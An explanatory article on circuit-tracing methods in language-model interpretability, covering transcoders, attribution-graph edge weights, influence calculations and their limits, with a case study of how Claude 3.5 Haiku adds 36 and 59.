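# Tracing causal paths through language model circuits when features are polysemantic

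## Transformers, polysemantic units and the idea of a causal path

Circuit tracing is a set of methods for finding out how a language model produced a particular word. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains the behaviour of neural networks from their internal computations. Circuit tracing mainly produces attribution graphs. Each graph maps the internal steps a model took to produce one token (a word or part of a word) in response to one prompt. The nodes represent the prompt's tokens, learned units called features, whatever the features don't capture, and the candidate outputs. Each edge has a number that measures one node's effect on another.

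*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) developed the technique these graphs use to trace features through a model's layers. The graphs took their present form in March 2025, in two companion papers from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method, mostly using a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

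People often use an attribution graph to learn whether a model worked out an answer or had it stored. But the graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, so a stored answer in the graph may be an artefact of the substitute.

### How a transformer produces a token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately.

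Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

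$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector with which the token starts. (The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before each part.) After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

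The input to each component is a sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so we can ask how much of a logit came from a given component, how much of that component's input came from an earlier one, and so on back to the prompt. A chain like this is a causal path, meaning that a change at its start should carry through to its end.

Attention fits this picture fairly well. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. If $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, a head adds the following to position $t$:

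$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

The attention pattern $A$ determines how strongly position $t$ attends to each position $s$. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head reads from $s$ and what it writes to $t$. Elhage and colleagues separate these functions into the QK (query-key) circuit, which produces the pattern, and the OV (output-value) circuit, which determines the content moved. When the pattern is held fixed, the head is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output and the contributions of different sources add up. Attribution graphs hold the pattern fixed to get this linearity, so they do not explain why the model attended to those positions.

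Paths are harder to trace through the MLP. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A typical nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Whether a neuron fires depends on its total input, so one cannot find the output by working out each source's contribution separately and adding them up. Elhage and colleagues wrote out all the paths only for small transformers without MLPs, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness.

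### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons seem like natural nodes for a map of the computation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of its predecessor GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. A path through a polysemantic neuron is hard to read because the node's label would list several things, most of them unrelated to the prompt.

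The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose a model has only one number to record two rare concepts. It can store the first as a positive value and the second as a negative value. A ReLU then recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to the negated number recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both concepts occur together, which happens less often the rarer they are. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that as two concepts sharing one dimension become rarer, the fraction of variance a ReLU readout leaves unexplained approaches zero, whereas in the same limit every purely linear readout leaves at least half unexplained.

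Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small ReLU networks on synthetic inputs, e.g. with five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rare, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, i.e. when one property is present, others appear to be faintly present too, but for rare properties the benefit of storing more of them can outweigh the interference.

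For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network whose concept directions are perpendicular, and so do not overlap, can still have polysemantic neurons if those directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Some neurons that seem to mix concepts may also be responding to a shared spelling. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared how much neuron activity overlaps when the same word has different meanings ("bank" as lender and as riverside) and when different words have the same meaning. Shared word form produced more overlap than shared meaning in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

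The standard remedy for polysemantic neurons is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the model's activation vectors from a few of them. Each learned unit, called a feature, is active on few inputs, and researchers hope it stands for one readable concept or role. But features can be polysemantic too. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of SAE features still blend different senses of a word. This is easy to miss because papers on superposition often use "feature" to mean the concept itself, which suggests that learned units and concepts match one to one.

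### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point. Tracing a path requires knowing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, which is hard to work out with SAEs. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its effect on a later feature changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that lies before an MLP. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature helps to activate some feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether on other prompts the Polish surname feature fires while the later feature stays inactive.

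A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP itself. It is a wider layer that takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$) determines what activates it, and its decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$) determines what it adds to the residual stream. Training minimises the squared difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the MLP's output, plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

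When the transcoder replaces the MLP, the nonlinearity is inside the individual features. If attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, there are only additions and matrix multiplications between one feature's output and the next feature's input. A connection at a single token position is then the product of the earlier feature's activation on the prompt and a weight that is the same for all prompts. An SAE cannot supply such a weight for the surname example.

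Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The drawback of a transcoder is that it replaces the model's own computation, whereas an SAE rebuilds activations and leaves that computation in place. A transcoder's training rewards matching the outputs, regardless of how the transcoder obtains them, so it could in principle store answers that the model calculates. Researchers can check for this in toy models whose mechanism they know.

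The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), in which a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features there are

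$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell).$$

The JumpReLU function passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from features at that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

The training loss again has two parts. The reconstruction part is the squared error of these estimates, summed over the layers. The sparsity part is

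$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all its decoder vectors end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The tanh function climbs from zero and levels off at one, so the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors closes a loophole, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

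The cross-layer design suits models that repeat or amplify the same information across successive layers. One CLT feature can replace a series of near-identical PLT features, which makes paths shorter and easier to read. This replacement also gives the CLT a different causal structure from the model, which computes layer by layer.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features yields a replacement model. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model, and add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The result is a local replacement model, which the attribution graph depicts.

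### Rules, lookup tables and the word "direct"

A shop assistant who has to add 8% tax to a price of $7.50 can calculate the tax, 60 cents, and add it to get $8.10. Or the assistant can read $8.10 off a card by the till that lists common prices with tax included. Both methods give the same total for every price on the card, so a customer who sees only totals cannot tell which one the assistant used. The methods give different totals when someone interferes with an intermediate step. If the assistant comes to believe that the rate is 10%, the calculated total rises to $8.25, while the total on the card stays at $8.10.

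A language model that completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin" may first arrive at Texas and then at the capital of Texas. It may also have memorised the completion from similar sentences in training. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that both happen in parallel on this prompt, so searching for a single method can be a mistake.

Lookup can also be a step within a calculation. The assistant might use a card to look up the tax on $7 and the tax on 50 cents, then add the two. Ameisen and colleagues describe similar lookup-table features in addition, each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs and promotes the matching result. One fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. A long path may therefore contain stored answers, so counting its steps is not enough to identify a rule.

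In an attribution graph, a direct edge is an effect of one node on another that passes through no other feature. The effect may stay at one token position or travel through attention heads to another. A direct edge from a prompt token to an output includes no intermediate result such as Texas, so it may indicate a memorised association. The word "direct" can also mislead readers, because in everyday speech working out a sum directly means calculating it instead of looking it up.

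The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues analysed in their 2021 framework. It only embeds a token and unembeds it again, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. Larger models keep this path, which often seems to store pairs like "Barack" and "Obama" and involves nothing resembling a calculation. Conversely, a direct edge in a CLT graph calls for some caution, because it can span work that the model spreads over several layers.

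### Three standards for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues judge attribution graphs by interpretability, sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness. Interpretability is how well people can understand the features and follow the graph as a whole. It is the easiest of the three to overrate. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature can have a good verbal description even if the network doesn't use it. They cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

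Sufficiency is how well the graph accounts for the model's behaviour. One test runs the replacement model without any corrections and checks how often its most likely next token matches the original model's. A less strict test measures how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and how much from error nodes, which represent the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

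Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model works by the same mechanisms as the original. Agreement on outputs cannot establish it. The local replacement model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on its prompt only because the corrections make up any difference. Even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a function that differs from the model's on unfamiliar text. Researchers therefore change a feature's activity inside the original model and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph.

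Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a requirement, because several mechanisms may contribute to an answer in parallel, and a mechanism can be real and worth identifying even if the model would reach the same answer without it. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention, and report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

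## How an attribution graph splits one prediction into paths

An attribution graph starts from an ordinary run of the model on one prompt. Researchers record the attention patterns, normalisation factors, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer and token position. They then rewrite the run in terms of transcoder features, without changing any of the numbers, and use algebra to calculate the graph's edges.

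### Building the local replacement model

The first step is to replace each MLP with transcoder features, whose combined output at layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^\ell$, an estimate of the MLP's output. The estimate is never perfect, and an error at one layer alters the input to the next. When Ameisen and colleagues let these errors accumulate in their 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of their test prompts.

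An attention head sets its pattern by comparing vectors at different positions and passing the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to one. A feature can therefore change where a later head attends, and the effect is not proportional to the feature's activation. Researchers exclude this effect by treating the attention patterns from the recorded run as constants, which leaves each head linear.

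Normalisation causes a similar difficulty because it divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size, so if one contribution grew, the others would shrink. Researchers fix the divisor at its recorded value, which turns normalisation into multiplication by a constant.

Finally, they add the errors back. At each layer and token position the error is

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell ,$$

where $y^\ell$ is the recorded output of the original MLP. Each error is a fixed vector that applies only to this prompt.

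The result matches the original model at every layer. At the first layer, both models receive the same token embeddings. The frozen attention heads produce the same output as the original heads, and the features plus the error give $\hat{y}^1 + e^1 = y^1$. The second layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

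### How a feature's input becomes a sum

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. If a feature $t$ is active on the prompt, its input is above the threshold, so its activation equals its input. That input is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, which is the sum of what all earlier components wrote to it.

Dunefsky and colleagues obtain the central result by substituting that sum into the dot product. In the simplest case, with per-layer transcoders, one token position and no attention, it reads

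$$h_t = f_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot f_t) + \sum_\ell f_t \cdot e^\ell .$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $f_t$ is its encoder vector and $x_0$ is the token's embedding. Each earlier feature $s$ has an activation $a_s$ and a decoder vector $d_s$. The formula leaves out bias terms and the constant factors from normalisation. If $a_s$ is 2 and $d_s \cdot f_t$ is 1.5, feature $s$ contributes 3 to the input of feature $t$. A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing. Including the errors makes the equation exact, and Dunefsky and colleagues give an approximate version without them.

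Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also pointed out, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, that inserting SAEs and transcoders makes the computation strictly linear, apart from the formation of attention patterns. This removes a trade-off between speed and accuracy that limited earlier methods. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for making these graphs, explain that researchers used to measure each feature's effect by setting the feature to zero and running the model again, which takes thousands of runs when thousands of features are active. Gradient-based estimates were faster but less accurate.

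### The weight of an edge

With attention included, a feature at one token position can also affect features at later positions. The general formula for an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

(The letter $A$ stood for attention patterns earlier; from here on it stands for edges.) The activation $a_s$ measures how strongly the source fires on this prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input for each unit of source activation, with everything else in the local replacement model held fixed. For cross-layer features, Ameisen and colleagues compute it as

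$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} .$$

The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The encoder vector $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction in the residual stream that the target responds to. The Jacobian $J$, a matrix of slopes, maps that direction back through the intervening attention layers to where the source writes. The product with the decoder vector then measures how much of the source's output lies along the mapped direction.

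The edge weight is a sum because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Suppose the source is at layer 3 and the target at layer 6. The source's outputs at layers 3, 4 and 5 can all reach the target, but its output at layer 6 is written after the target reads its input. If the three outputs contribute 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 per unit of activation, the weight is 1.5. The edge shows only this total, so a reader cannot see that one contribution is negative. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same sum over layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 with per-layer transcoders, so the sum has only one term.

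The Jacobian covers only the routes that stay linear once researchers have frozen the patterns and divisors and blocked every path through an MLP. Ameisen and colleagues expand it as

$$J_{c_s,\ell_s \to c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p , \qquad \pi_p = \prod_i \pi_i ,$$

where $p$ runs over all paths from the source's position and layer to the target's. At each layer, a path takes one of two kinds of step. A residual step stays at the same token position and leaves the vector unchanged, so its $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix. An attention step goes through one head, possibly to a later position, and its $\pi_i$ is the head's $W_O W_V$ matrix multiplied by the frozen attention weight. Multiplying the steps gives the effect of a path, and adding the paths gives the Jacobian.

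For example, with two layers of one head each, there are four paths from a source at the first token to a target at the second. The vector can move to the second token in layer 1 and stay there through the residual stream, or it can stay at the first token and move in layer 2. Because a head can attend to its own position, the vector can also go through both heads, moving in one layer and keeping its position in the other, in either order. A single edge in the graph adds all four paths together. In a model with many heads and layers, the number of paths becomes enormous.

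A single backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder vector, gives the weights of all incoming edges at once, so nobody has to list the paths individually. As Dunefsky and colleagues describe, the pass multiplies the encoder vector at each head by the transpose of the head's $W_O W_V$ matrix and by the attention weight, which produces a new vector that acts like a feature at the earlier position. One can study this vector like any other feature, for instance by checking which tokens in the vocabulary match it best.

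The formula changes slightly for other nodes. An embedding or error node has no separate activation, so its own vector replaces the activation times the decoder vector. When the target is a logit, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) replaces the encoder vector with the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. Subtracting the average removes effects that raise all logits equally, because these would not change the model's probabilities.

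With all these nodes included, the input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} .$$

Hanna and Ameisen stress that the edge values are exact only when the attention patterns and normalisation divisors are held fixed. They limited the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features and built graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, each in a minute or two at most.

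### Three routes from one feature to another

The formulas separate three ways in which one feature can affect another. Ameisen and colleagues call them residual-direct, attention-direct and indirect.

On the residual-direct route, the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads from it at the same token position. The weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between, so it is the same for every prompt. On the attention-direct route, one or more attention heads carry the source's output to the target, so the weight depends on the prompt's attention patterns. An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of these two direct effects. An indirect route passes through other features and appears as a chain of edges.

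Ameisen and colleagues found both indirect and direct paths in a graph for a made-up acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer model continued with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" led to features that promote a D in the right place, and these led to features that promote "DAG". The "Digital" features also had direct edges to the output, which had to run through attention heads because the word and the output are at different positions.

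A direct edge does not necessarily represent a memorised answer. In the acronym graph, the direct edges appeared alongside a chain that assembled an acronym that had probably not appeared in the model's training data. An edge between two features at the same position may reflect a general rule, e.g. if a feature for plural subjects promotes plural verbs. The absence of an intermediate feature shows only that the transcoder did not represent one.

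Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an effect was direct or indirect in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continued with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "a" or "an", but the "accountant" features might instead have promoted "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero on examples that models got right and multiplied them by five on examples that models got wrong. For words that take "an", zeroing the features made the right article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. When they repeated the changes with all other features held fixed, leaving only the direct effect, zeroing did less harm and multiplying hurt as often as it helped. Direct effects alone therefore could not explain the result, and the intermediate features seem to matter.

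The residual-direct weights also show why a graph needs activations from a particular prompt. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They sampled the connections of 1,000 features and found that many of the largest positive weights joined features that never fired on the same token in about 150 million tokens of text. These weights don't affect an attribution graph, because a feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing edges.

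### Influence along all paths

Each edge describes only one step. A node's total effect on the output is the sum of its effects along every path of edges between them. A typical graph has about a hundred active features at each token position and can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate this sum with a matrix.

They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value. Then they divide the edges coming into each node by their total, so that the shares add up to one:

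$$\bar{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|} .$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $\bar{A}$ holds the paths with one edge, $\bar{A}^2$ holds those with two, and so on. Adding them gives the influence matrix

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The series always ends because every edge leads to a later stage of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use $B$ to decide which nodes to prune and to score how complete a graph is. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses the same method.

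Here is a small invented graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and contributes 3 to a "Texas" feature. An error node contributes 1 to "Texas", so "Texas" has an activation of 4. "Texas" contributes 4 to the "Austin" logit and "Dallas" contributes 1 directly, so the logit is 5. The graph leaves out whatever activated "Dallas".

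"Texas" gets three quarters of its input from "Dallas" and one quarter from the error node. "Austin" gets 0.8 of its input from "Texas" and 0.2 from "Dallas". These shares give three paths to the output:

| Path | Share of influence | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 0.2 | 1 |
| "Dallas" → "Texas" → "Austin" | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 3 |
| error → "Texas" → "Austin" | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 1 |

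"Dallas" therefore has an influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 on "Austin", and the error node has an influence of 0.2. "Texas" also has an influence of 0.8, because most of the influence from "Dallas" and all of the influence from the error node pass through it. Adding the influence scores of nodes on the same path would count that path twice.

On these numbers, the chain through "Texas" carries three times as much of the influence of "Dallas" as the shortcut does. A researcher would reasonably conclude that the model mostly computes the answer in two steps, with support from a weaker direct association.

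### What absolute values discard

All the edges in the Dallas graph are positive, so the shares of influence match the shares of the logit. The two can differ when some edges are negative. Suppose a node receives +5 from one feature and −4 from another, for a net input of 1. With absolute values, the shares are 5/9 and 4/9, which don't show that the second feature reduces the node's input. Signed shares would be 5 and −4, which are hard to interpret, and they are undefined when the contributions cancel completely.

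Paths can also cancel each other. If a feature adds 2 to a logit through one intermediate feature and subtracts 2 through another, its net effect is zero, but its influence score can still be high because the score ignores sign. This is reasonable for choosing which nodes to examine, since a feature that suppresses a wrong answer is part of the mechanism. The score is less suitable for judging how much a feature supports the answer, but the original edges keep their signs, so a researcher can recover that information by following individual paths.

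Positive and negative contributions from ordinary neurons cancel to a very large extent. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each attention-head channel. For 115 predictions, Oskin counted how many components it took to account for 90% of the direct contributions to the predicted token's logit. The median was 53 for the net total, in which positive and negative contributions cancel, 11,974 for the positive contributions alone, and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values.

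The choice also affected which components looked important. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the largest net contributions, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other logits. When the 16 with the largest absolute contributions were removed, the ratio was only 2.9, because some of these had been lowering the predicted token's logit. Transcoder features are much sparser than neurons, and Oskin counted only direct contributions, so the gap between the two rankings may be far smaller in an attribution graph. Still, the experiment is a good reason to check the signs of contributions before calling a high-influence feature a cause of the answer.

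Dividing by the total also discards the size of the input. A feature with inputs of 3 and 1 has the same shares as one with inputs of 300 and 100. The shares also don't show how far a feature is above its threshold, which matters for predicting what would happen if the input changed.

### Removing a node from the Dallas graph

Suppose we remove only "Dallas" from the small graph. "Texas" loses the 3 it received from "Dallas" and keeps the 1 from the error node. If the linear account still holds, "Texas" has an activation of 1 and sends 1 to "Austin". The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is also gone, so the logit falls from 5 to 1.

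But "Texas" is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold. If the threshold is 2, an input of 1 is too weak, so "Texas" switches off and the logit is 0. If the threshold is 0.5, "Texas" stays on and the logit is 1, as the linear account predicts. On the original prompt, "Texas" has an input of 4, well above either threshold, so the graph is the same in both cases and its edges can't be used to tell which prediction is right.

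The difference can be much larger. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and we remove the error node instead of "Dallas". The error node has only 0.2 of the influence, so the linear account predicts that the logit will fall from 5 to 4. But the input to "Texas" drops to 3, which switches "Texas" off and leaves only the direct contribution of 1 from "Dallas". The logit therefore falls from 5 to 1, a drop of four fifths.

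A researcher can avoid this mistake by running the local replacement model with its thresholds instead of inferring the answer from the edges. But the original model may still behave differently from the replacement model. Without "Dallas", its attention heads might attend to different tokens, and normalisation would use different divisors. A feature that was inactive, and so missing from the graph, might become active. The error, which the example keeps at 1, would probably change too, because it stands for part of what a real MLP computes from its input, and that input would be different.

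Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point but less accurate farther away. The comparison slightly overstates how well the model fits, because a Taylor approximation normally matches the function's slope as well as its value, while the error correction ensures only that the values match. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and the input on the prompt is 2, so the output is 4. A transcoder that computes $3x$ gives 6, so the error correction adds −2. The corrected transcoder now gives the right output, but its slope is 3 and the MLP's is 4. If the input rises to 3, the corrected transcoder gives 7 and the MLP gives 9.

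Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give an exact local replacement model, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output. A transcoder with a single feature for "capital of the state containing Dallas", which contributed 5 directly to "Austin", would also be exact. Its graph would show a lookup table, whereas the first graph showed mostly a two-step calculation. The algebra is equally valid for both graphs, so we cannot tell from it whether the stored answer belongs to the model or to the transcoder.

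Because a graph covers only one point, it also gives limited information about general rules. A review of attribution-graph research by several laboratories, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but finding its general method for adding two numbers requires comparing many prompts.

Oskin compared the sum of components' contributions with the effect of removing those components. In the 12-layer model, removing the components with the largest net contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of the sum of those contributions, because the remaining components received different inputs and made up for part of the loss. The Dallas graph had the opposite error, where a threshold made the real loss larger than predicted. So no simple correction would turn contributions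 into reliable predictions.

Normalisation also complicated the measurements. Removing components makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what is left. In the released version of GPT-2, this effect was so strong that the raw logit of the predicted token tended to rise after Oskin removed components that had supported it. Oskin therefore measured the token's lead over its strongest competitor.

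## Addition: where graphs show lookup tables

A lookup table in an attribution graph may come from the model or from the transcoder, and addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can compare the two. They can test all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100. Several groups have also studied addition without transcoders, by examining a model's neurons and residual stream directly.

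### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered 95. To find out what each feature in the graph does, they drew its operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid with one square for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The colour of a square shows how active the feature is on the "=" token for that sum. They adapted the idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which plotted neurons in this way.

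Researchers usually label a feature by reading a sample of the texts that activate it, and a sample can be misleading. An operand plot shows the feature's activity on every prompt of this form, so it fully describes when the feature fires on these prompts. It doesn't cover other kinds of text or show how the feature affects later features.

The shapes in the plots are easy to read. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes. Pairs with the same sum lie along a diagonal, so a feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines. The features for 36 + 59 fall into three main types:

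| Type | Example for rough size | Example for the last digit | Pattern in the operand plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add feature | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 | stripes |
| Lookup-table feature | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | a patch, or dots ten squares apart |
| Sum feature | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 | diagonal bands or lines |

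In the graph, "add" features activate lookup-table features, which activate sum features. This happens along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the size of the sum at low or moderate precision. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. Both kinds of information are needed to identify the sum, since 95 is the only number between 90 and 99 that ends in 5.

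Children learn at school to add 6 and 9, get 15, and carry the 1 to the tens column. The model's rough path instead estimates the whole sum, so there is nothing to carry. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They also graphed the answer in that longer conversation and found the same add, lookup-table and sum features.

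### Why a sum feature needs an intermediate step

A feature cannot recognise a sum in a single step. Ameisen and colleagues explain this with what they call the parallelogram constraint. Suppose a feature reads information about two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that attention heads have copied to the "=" token. Each number makes its own contribution to the feature's input, so the input has the form

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c .$$

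Now compare two pairs that sum to 5, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, with the pairs we get by exchanging their second numbers:

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4) .$$

If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are above its threshold, so their total is more than twice the threshold. The total on the right is the same, so at least one of those inputs is also above the threshold. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. The same argument works for any two pairs, so no feature that reads the numbers in this way can fire for every pair that sums to 5 and for no others.

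Some intermediate step is needed, and lookup-table features can provide it. One feature can fire for 1 + 4 and another for 2 + 3, and a later feature can respond to either.

The constraint applies to lookup-table features too. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "_6 + _9" feature (the underscore stands for any digits) as responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 in either order. If it fires for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, it must also fire for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless it depends on an earlier intermediate step.

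The proof assumes that the contributions of the two numbers add up. This holds if attention patterns and normalisation stay the same from one sum to the next, which is only approximately true in a real model. The proof also doesn't determine the form of the intermediate step, which could be a lookup table or any other set of units that combines the two numbers in a suitable nonlinear way.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

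Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing groups of features in the original model. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal activity, kept the attention patterns fixed, and recorded the effects on later features and the answer.

The paths were largely separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number also suppressed "_6 + _9", "the sum ends in 5" and the features for sums ending in 95, but left the rough estimate near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened the rough path without disturbing the last digit. Suppressing "_6 + _9" itself spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5 around the correct answer.

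The exact answers were harder to explain. With the "_6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. It might have added the remaining last digit, 9, to itself and got 18, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiments support the division into paths, but they don't show that anyone can predict the answer from the labels of the remaining features.

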